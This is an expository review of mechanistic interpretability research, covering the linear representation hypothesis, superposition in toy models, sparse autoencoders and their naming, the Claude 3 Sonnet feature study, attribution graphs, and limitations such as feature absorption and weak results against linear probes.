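Othello-GPT represents "this disc is mine" with a direction in its activation space, so no single unit has to carry that content. Many interpretability researchers assume that most features work like this. Their linear representation hypothesis holds that a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as

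$$a(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector for an input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. Only the sum has to be linear. Recognizing a dog in a picture may take many nonlinear steps, but the layer then holds the result as a certain amount of one fixed direction.

A code with one unit for *furry* and one for *lives in water* fits this formula, with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions gives, for example, (0.6, 0.8) for *furry* and (−0.8, 0.6) for *lives in water*. An otter has both properties, so its vector in the rotated code is the sum of the two directions, (−0.2, 1.4). Neither number represents a single property. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the *furry* direction and adding the results gives the value for *furry*: 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1. The same calculation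 for *lives in water* also gives 1. The code is still featural, but its vehicles are directions instead of units.

This calculation is called a dot product, and every unit in the next layer already performs one on its inputs. A unit with incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.8 therefore picks out furriness in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to use linear features.

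Whether features line up with units depends partly on the kind of layer. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Nothing in the residual stream acts on one unit at a time. An engineer could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect its individual units to mean anything. In a layer where a squashing function acts on each unit separately, a rotation would change the model's behaviour, and training somewhat favours features that line up with units. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis. But many units are polysemantic even in these layers, and the leading explanation is that the layer holds more features than it has units.

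### Three features in two units

Two units have room for only two directions at right angles. A third feature fits if the directions may overlap. Suppose three directions lie at 120 degrees to one another:

$$\phi_1=(1,\,0)\qquad \phi_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)\qquad \phi_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with any other direction it is −0.5. An observer can read the layer by taking the dot product of its activation vector with each direction and replacing negative results with zero.

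| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, with 2 at strength 0.3 | (0.85, 0.26) | 0.85, −0.2, −0.65 | 0.85, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readings are exact. With two active at full strength, they show the right features at half their strength. With all three active, the directions cancel out and the layer appears to hold nothing. A weak feature can also disappear next to a strong one, as in the last row. Elhage and colleagues call these effects interference.

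Interference distorts the readings only when features occur together, so what matters is how often they do. Suppose each feature is active at strength 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two active features produce a total squared error of 0.5, and three produce an error of 3, so the average error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3\times 3 = 1.5p^2+1.5p^3$$

The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a unit each, drop feature 3 and always guess its average value, $p$. The mean squared error is then $p(1-p)$.

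| Probability that a feature is active | Non-empty inputs with two or more active | Average error, all three overlapping | Average error, third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 33⅓% | 37% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Dropping a feature is better when features are common, but overlap is better when each feature is active less than one third of the time. When each feature is active 1% of the time, the error from overlap is about 65 times smaller than the error from dropping a feature. Researchers call rarely active features sparse. They use the term superposition for storing more features than there are units by giving the features overlapping directions.

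### What small trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds arrangements like this by itself. Their toy model compresses the strengths of $n$ features into $m$ hidden units, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx \qquad\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The second step takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The training inputs are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

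$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error on it counts.

When a network has five features and two units, the number of features it represents depends on how sparse they are. If the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones as directions at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

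Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition, because every overlap causes an error. With the ReLU, negative overlaps do no harm as long as only one feature is active. A pentagon also has positive overlaps, since neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. A negative bias can remove this noise, but it also lowers the readings of weaker features. Making the directions 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.45 gives a single feature at full strength a reading of 1 and its neighbours 0, but a feature at half strength gets a reading of 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias.

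A feature's sparsity and importance together determine whether and how a layer stores it. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways for one unit to handle two features. It can keep only the first, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions, which fails when both are active. As they varied the second feature's importance and the sparsity of both, the best solution changed abruptly from one of these to another.

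They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is its length and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction at length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the 120-degree example, each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The trained features clustered around a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

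| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network seems to arrange its features in small groups, each at right angles to all the others, so a feature can interfere only with the others in its group.

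Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so superposition in these toy models is well established. The shapes are a less reliable guide to real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect they are partly a quirk of the toy model, and the Redwood group found the boundaries between solutions differ considerably with other squashing functions.

Real features also tend to come in groups, such as fur, ears and eyes. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together, the network gave them directions at right angles if it had room. Otherwise, it merged them into one direction and no longer distinguished them. Someone looking for separate fur and ear directions in such a network would find only one for both. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions, where they rarely interfered with each other.

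### How many directions fit

Large layers can fit far more overlapping directions than the toy models suggest. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $d$.

Two random directions in a large layer are almost always close to right angles. If each of a direction's $d$ entries is randomly set to either $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, the dot product of two such directions is a sum of $d$ terms, each $1/d$ or $-1/d$. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is 0.7 for two units and 0.01 for 10,000 units.

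The probability that a dot product is larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs. As long as $N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ is no more than 1, there must therefore be a set in which every pair stays within the limit. This allows

$$N=e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. For a limit of 0.1, which keeps all the angles between 84 and 96 degrees, 5,000 units have room for at least 268,000 directions and 10,000 units for 72 billion.

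A layer could not use 72 billion features if many of them were active at once. With random directions in 10,000 units, each active feature adds about 0.01 or −0.01 to the reading of every other feature. If $k$ features are active, the combined noise is about $0.01\sqrt k$. With 100 active features the noise is 0.1, which a bias can remove. With 2,500 it is 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from a feature at half strength.

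Elhage and colleagues derive a limit from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To recover $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active, a layer needs a number of units at least proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. If $k$ stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features also increases the number active at once, to about $pn$. The required number of units is then proportional to

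$$n\,p\log(1/p)$$

so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of units. How many fit per unit depends on how rare they are. The limit rises fivefold when features become active 1% of the time instead of 10%, and nearly sevenfold again at 0.1%.

Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people who are only modestly well known, including some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text. Giving each such person a unit would waste most of a layer on people who are almost never mentioned.

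### Why units respond to unrelated things

If every feature direction lined up with a unit, a layer could hold only one feature per unit. (Using opposite directions would double this, but a unit's output can't be negative after a ReLU.) If a layer holds more features than that, some directions have to spread over several units, and some units have to take part in several features. In the 120-degree example, the second unit rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. As in coarse coding, only the combination of activations identifies the feature.

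Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with five hidden units to represent ten features. They applied a ReLU to the hidden units as well as the output, which made features more likely to align with individual units. When the features were common, each unit represented one feature. As the features became sparser, more units became polysemantic, meaning that they represented several features, and some networks had both kinds of unit.

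Another toy network had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 numbers with 40 hidden units. If the numbers don't share units, each needs two, one that responds when it is positive and one when it is negative, so 40 units could handle only 20 numbers. When the numbers were usually zero, the trained networks handled more than 20. Networks can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

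Many units in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. The main feature produces nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations. A list of the unit's top inputs would therefore miss the mixture of features behind its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in units of real language models.

Superposition may also explain why one unit responds to things as different as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Features that seldom appear together can share a unit with little interference, and such features are often unrelated.

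However, polysemantic units can arise without superposition, so they do not prove it. In the rotated code for otters, both units respond to both properties, although there are as many units as features. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose in a network with enough units for all its features, and conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The best evidence for it is that sparse autoencoders find far more interpretable directions than a layer has units, but they can also find interpretable directions in networks without superposition.

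Researchers can also try to prevent superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on hidden activations removes it, but the network then makes larger errors. Elhage and colleagues expect the increase in error to be large in a language model, because so many of its features are rare. In a comment published with their paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer are more hopeful. They gave toy models many more units and changed the training, and report that, at least in some limiting cases, having one feature per unit may not increase the errors.

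### Combining features and packing them

In Olah's 2023 note, composition means that features combine freely, and superposition means that they share units because they rarely or never occur together. The two compete for the same room, and they also differ in how easily an observer can read them, as four on-off codes for the note's four colours and four shapes show:

| Code | Units | How to read "red" | Two objects at once |
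|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per coloured shape | 16 | Add up the four units for red shapes | Both objects are readable |
| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | Read one unit | The colours and shapes are readable, but not which go together |
| Three shared units for colour, three for shape | 6 | Take a weighted sum of three units | Colours can merge, and so can shapes |
| Arbitrary patterns over four units | 4 | Usually impossible with one weighted sum | Patterns merge |

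The code with six units mixes composition and superposition. For example, three of the units could represent red as 110, green as 101, blue as 011 and black as 000. Adding the first two units and subtracting the third gives 2 for red and 0 for the other colours. But if a red and a green object appear together and turn on all three units, the corresponding sums for red, green and blue are all 1, so the observer can't tell which colours are present.

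Composition needs more units than superposition, but one dot product reads each feature exactly, and an observer who has learned eight features can read all sixteen coloured shapes. In superposition, features interfere with each other, and removing the interference takes a nonlinear step, such as adding a bias and applying a ReLU. An observer must therefore separate the layer into more features than it has units before reading it.

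If all the feature directions are at right angles, an observer can find one, remove it from the activations and look for the next. This doesn't work when a layer holds more features than it has units, because the directions can't all be at right angles. In the 120-degree example, removing the direction for feature 1 leaves (0, 0.87) for feature 2 and (0, −0.87) for feature 3, which then look like opposite ends of a single property.

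Olah also points out that a linear probe can detect a property for which the network has no feature. In the code with 16 units, the network has a feature for each coloured shape but none for red. A linear probe for red still works perfectly, because it can add up the four units for red shapes.

Interference also affects the weights between features. In the 120-degree example, activating feature 2 changes the dot product for feature 1 by −0.5, even though nothing in the task connects the two. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than just its output on one example, because anyone reading the weights would see accidental connections mixed in with useful ones.

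An attacker could also exploit these overlaps. If a feature overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.01 each, changing each of the others by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the first feature's reading by 0.5. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Such attacks on real networks also have other explanations, and Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to them.

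Further training can make features harder to read as well. Masip and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a network can forget a feature while it learns a new task. The feature's direction may shrink or turn towards other directions, which leaves it a smaller share of a dimension. Or the direction may turn without losing any of that share, while later layers keep reading the old direction. In the second case the information is intact, and realigning the later layers makes it readable again. A probe trained before the change would also need realigning.

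### Days on a circle and counts on a curve

Some features need more than one direction. The days of the week form a cycle, so it is natural to represent them as seven points on a circle. If Monday is at angle 0, each further day adds 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, and the day at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Neither coordinate is much use alone, since the first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. Together they make counting days simple, because moving three days ahead is a rotation of about 154 degrees from any starting day.

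*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports such circles for weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them in calculations that wrap around, such as adding days to a weekday. The paper broadens the superposition hypothesis so that a feature can occupy several dimensions. The activation vector is still a sum, but some of its terms are points in a plane instead of multiples of a single direction.

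A circle of days is weak evidence that the network represents the week as a cycle, unless the order of the days and the points between them also mean something. The five features in the toy model's pentagon lie around a circle too, although they have no natural order and nothing meaningful lies between them. Seven linear probes, one for each day of the week, would work on either arrangement, so accurate probes wouldn't show which one the network has.

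Sentences that leave the day uncertain provide a better test. Suppose a model reads that something happens on Monday or Wednesday. If it represents the uncertainty as a position along the circle, the result should lie on the circle near Tuesday. If it averages its patterns for Monday and Wednesday, the result should lie in the same direction from the centre but at only 0.62 of the radius. For days three apart, this falls to 0.22.

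*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines such cases in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They cover every pair of weekdays at five levels of confidence, from always the first day to always the second. As its title indicates, the paper argues that the weekdays form spokes rather than a ring. If so, they are closer to separate directions from a common centre, and the linear hypothesis needs less revision than the earlier findings of circles suggested.

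Counts raise a similar problem. Suppose a network tracks the number of characters in a line as an amount of one direction. A unit in the next layer can then respond to every count above five, but not to five alone, because its input only rises or only falls as the count grows. If the network instead represents a count $n$ as the point $(n, n^2)$, the counts lie on a curve. A unit with weights of 10 and −1 and a bias of −24 receives

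$$10n-n^2-24$$

which is 1 for a count of five, 0 for four and six, and negative for all other whole numbers. After a ReLU, the unit responds only to five. So a network may have good reason to bend a feature that people think of as a straight line.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

The most impressive evidence for the linear hypothesis is a prediction about Othello-GPT. Nonlinear probes could read the network's board and linear ones could not, which seemed to count against the hypothesis. In a comment on the toy-models paper, Nanda recounts that Olah suggested at the time that the network might still be linear in some other set of features. Nanda then found directions for such features, *mine* and *yours*.

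The same episode shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, so a defender can answer each failure by proposing different features. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. They concede that this is slightly circular, and nobody can check it directly for a given model. In Othello, the new features were justified because editing them changed the network's moves correctly. Without a test like that, changing the features protects the hypothesis from refutation without providing evidence for it.

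Elhage and colleagues also describe a scheme that would be a clear exception. A network could store two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single activation by keeping one decimal place of the first and adding the second after it, so that 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.37. No weighted sum can then separate them. A network can only approximate the sudden jumps this scheme involves, but even a rough version loses less information than a linear code that stores one of the numbers or their average. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such schemes widely, since later layers would have to decode the numbers before computing with them.

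Word order is a more common difficulty. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that if a sentence's vector is simply the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. In seven language models, they closely approximated the activations with a sum whose terms each combine a word with its role, such as subject or object. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the terms are plain concepts, but the revised formula is still a sum.

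Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear features represent every concept best, from a weak one, that they represent some concepts well. Accurate linear probes and successful interventions along single directions support the weak version. They argue against the strong version by citing features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several connected parts of the activation space, and they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Someone who finds a direction for one feature therefore still has to test whether the next feature has one.

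## How are features extracted and named, and how far can they be trusted?

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder, which requires neither step, is a separate network trained on the activation vectors of the network being studied. It learns a set of directions that add up to those vectors, and someone then has to work out what each direction stands for.

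### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a strength for each feature:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the feature's own weights and bias. An autoencoder has more features than the layer has units, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero, so researchers call the list of strengths a sparse code. The decoder gives each feature a direction $d_i$ and adds up the directions of the active features:

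$$\hat x=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Apart from the constant vector $c$, this is the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. The set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the autoencoder should accept for a sparser code. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction prevents a trick in which the autoencoder makes all the strengths tiny and all the directions long.

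It would be more natural to penalize the number of active features. But that number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, it gives training no indication of which way to adjust the weights. Penalizing the strengths solves this problem and creates another. Suppose one feature is present at strength $s$, and its direction has length 1. The loss is then $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at

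$$f=s-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 for a feature whose true strength is 1, and 0 for a feature whose true strength is 0.1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs are meant to avoid it. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced one that determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

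| Design | Which features are active | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those with a positive reading | $\lambda$ |
| Gated | Those that pass a separate on-off test | $\lambda$ |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | $\lambda$ and details of how the thresholds train |
| Top-k | The $k$ strongest for each input | $k$ |
| Batch Top-k | The $kB$ strongest across a batch of $B$ inputs | $k$ |

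The last design lets some inputs have more active features than others. If $k$ is 2 and a batch has two inputs, the autoencoder keeps the four strongest readings across the batch, and three may belong to the same input. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU reconstructs activations best at a given level of sparsity, but that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an autoencoder more useful for other tasks.

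### Giving a feature a name

Researchers name a feature much as they interpret a unit, by describing the inputs that activate it most strongly and checking whether the description predicts its activation on new inputs.

Most features are named by language models, because people can't read millions of lists of examples. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, the small model gpt-4o-mini named one feature of the language model Llama 3.1 8B "references to London and its related entities". The feature's page uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 3.1 million tokens in total. A feature that is active on one token in a million would therefore appear only about three times.

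A feature's apparent meaning also depends on which examples are used to interpret it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the images above an activation threshold tend to be ones that barely pass it, so a small change of threshold can replace many of them and make the feature appear to mean something else. They suggest weighting every image $x$ by $e^{\beta s(x)}$ instead, where $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets how much strong activations count. In an artificial test, a small increase in the required activation changed the thresholded collection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the weighted one.

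A good test of a feature's description includes near misses, which are inputs that the description should exclude but a similar one would include. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples, better supported if it predicts activation on unseen inputs, and better still if its predictions also hold for near misses.

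Finally, researchers change the feature's strength and watch the output, which they call steering. To change the strength of feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, they can edit the activation vector like this:

$$x'=x+(f_i'-f_i)\,d_i$$

This edit keeps whatever part of $x$ the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Using the decoder's output instead would remove that part as well, and this alone might change the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing the result with edits of the same size that are unrelated to the feature.

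### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In 2024, Templeton and his co-authors applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Earlier studies had used much smaller models, and it wasn't clear that the method would work on a large one. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
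|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that wasn't active on any of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. They accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the decomposition missed up to 35%.

The best-known feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It was the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages. When the researchers fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

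To measure how specific its Golden Gate Bridge feature is, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 passages that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Passages that activated the feature strongly scored high, but other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments also activated it weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by the same ratings, the median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid".

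Templeton and colleagues answer such worries by pointing out that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a good reason to name a feature after its strongest examples, but it doesn't show what the feature contributes at ordinary strength. Steering the feature at ten times its maximum activation doesn't show this either, because the model never reaches that level by itself.

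*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested another feature more convincingly, because it tried several rival descriptions. The feature became active when a short Python program misspelled the variable *right* as *rihgt*. It did the same in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. The same misspelling in ordinary English left it inactive, so it didn't detect typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, which suggests it stands for errors in code.

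The researchers then raised the feature to three times its maximum strength while the model read correct code, and the model predicted an error message. When they set the feature to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. Both the triggers and the effects support the description, although the researchers suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

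The dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even with the largest autoencoder, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that finding a separate feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features.

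A model may represent information even when the dictionary has no feature for it. For example, it could represent New York City by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". If the model identifies some boroughs in this way, a larger dictionary might eventually contain a feature for each of them, even though the model itself has no such features. The researchers instead take the missing features as a sign that the model has many more features than they found.

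They also checked that the autoencoder wasn't just rediscovering the model's units. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no unit in an earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly selected features were also easier to interpret than randomly selected units.

### Following a feature through the network

Researchers can combine evidence about what activates a feature with evidence about how the model uses it, as they did for an addition feature. In computer code, this feature is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not if the function multiplies them. It is even active on a function that only calls another function that adds. The researchers also estimated each feature's attribution, which is how much turning the feature off would change the model's prediction. When the model had to work out the result of running an addition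 function, the addition feature had one of the ten strongest attributions.

In a further test of the addition feature, researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its maximum. The model output 3 instead of 2 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

Attributions like these connect one feature with the output. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, also traces connections between features. It replaces parts of the model with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes a component's input and predicts its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it takes in. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt, in which points represent active features and arrows show how much each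 feature contributes to others and to the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared features for smallness and for the request for an opposite, which together led to features for largeness. Features specific to each language led to the right word. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, takes the graphs' similarity as a hint that the model's knowledge generalizes across languages.

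A researcher who looked only at what activates the "opposite" feature might describe it as "text that asks for an antonym". The graph also shows that the feature helps turn *small* into *large*. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the feature with one for synonyms, and the model then produced words similar to "small" in each language. We would not expect this effect if the original feature only recognized the question.

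However, an attribution graph describes an approximation of the model. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoder features replaced the components they imitate in an 18-layer model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. To match the original model on a given prompt, researchers add back what the features fail to reproduce at each layer and keep the attention patterns fixed. Because those patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to some words rather than others.

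### Another autoencoder, other features

The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary and even on the random numbers that training starts from. This casts doubt on the idea that features are parts of the network, because if they were, two good autoencoders should find the same ones.

When the dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, a feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries may describe the model in more detail, but splitting can also produce features that the network doesn't have.

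The earlier code has one unit for each of four colours and one for each of four shapes. The vector for a red square has a 1 for *red* and a 1 for *square*, so its length is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. An autoencoder with eight features can match these units exactly, with two features active at strength 1 for each object. An autoencoder with sixteen features can instead give every coloured shape its own direction and represent a red square with one feature at strength 1.41. Both reconstruct every object perfectly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $1.41\lambda$ for the second. Training therefore favours the second, and an observer would conclude that the network has sixteen features when it has eight.

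The same arithmetic explains feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2025. Suppose the layer has one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". The vector for "short" is the sum of the two. A dictionary that keeps these directions separate needs two active features to reproduce that vector. A sparser dictionary tilts the "short" feature halfway towards the S direction, so it can reproduce the whole vector alone. The S feature then stays inactive on "short" but still activates on the other S words.

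| Input | Active features in the honest dictionary | Penalty | Active features after absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | S | $\lambda$ | S | $\lambda$ |
| "short" | S and "short" | $2\lambda$ | "short" | $1.41\lambda$ |

The S feature's top inputs will all be words that start with S, so the name will look right. But the list leaves out the S words on which the feature should have been active and wasn't. A linear probe for S can reveal these misses, because it also gives a high reading on "short", where the feature is inactive. So an inactive feature doesn't show that the property is absent, which matters a great deal if the feature is meant to warn of something dangerous.

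Training the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed also changes the dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than 50% of the features are the same. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to return, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Training several autoencoders and keeping the features they share helps, but it doesn't show that those features are the network's own. In the example of colours and shapes, every run might find the same sixteen coloured shapes.

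Researchers can test recovery directly by generating data from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another such test, in which a Top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of 128 features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check how many of them an autoencoder has recovered.

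Dictionary learning provably finds the true directions if those directions are close enough to perpendicular and certain other conditions hold. When the directions overlap more, different sparse sums of them can produce the same vector. Joshi and colleagues conclude that training an autoencoder shows only that its features are one sparse way of reconstructing the activations. Showing that they are the only way would take further assumptions or evidence.

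### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and scored the features with the usual automatic naming methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the overall scores were similar to those for trained networks in several settings. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared autoencoders with versions in which some components were random.

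Features from an untrained network can score highly because even random weights give different activations for different words. An autoencoder may therefore find a feature that is active only on "bridge". A language model will name it correctly, and the feature will score well because the name predicts where it is active. The score is accurate, but the feature reflects the input text, since the network has learned nothing about bridges.

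This is the same problem that control tasks address for probes. A naming score is much more informative when researchers also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network and report the difference. The result also counts more against some features than others. A feature for a single word could easily exist without training. It is hard to see how random weights would produce the code-error feature, which distinguishes the same misspelling in code and in prose, and which makes the model predict or ignore an error when researchers change it. But researchers examine few of the features in a dictionary of millions this carefully.

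### Comparisons with simple probes

By 2025, researchers had begun to ask whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at practical tasks. One test is to train a probe on the sparse code and compare it with one trained on the original activations.

The encoder computes the sparse code from the activations, so the code can't contain more information about a property than they do. It could still make the property easier for a probe to learn. If one feature already represents the property, the probe should need only a few labelled examples to find that feature, and should be less likely to learn a shortcut.

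*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this hope and found little support for it. Averaged over datasets, probes on the sparse code did worse than ordinary linear probes in every setting tested, although they sometimes did better on a single dataset. The researchers also combined sparse-code probes with other probes, in case they contributed something different, but found no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared each time they put more work into the ordinary probes.

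A Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reached a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested the detectors on prompts of a different kind from the training examples. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoder features and took little compute, even though a feature with a real meaning should have an advantage on such prompts over a probe that has learned a shortcut. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The decision is significant because several members of the team had developed the gated design.

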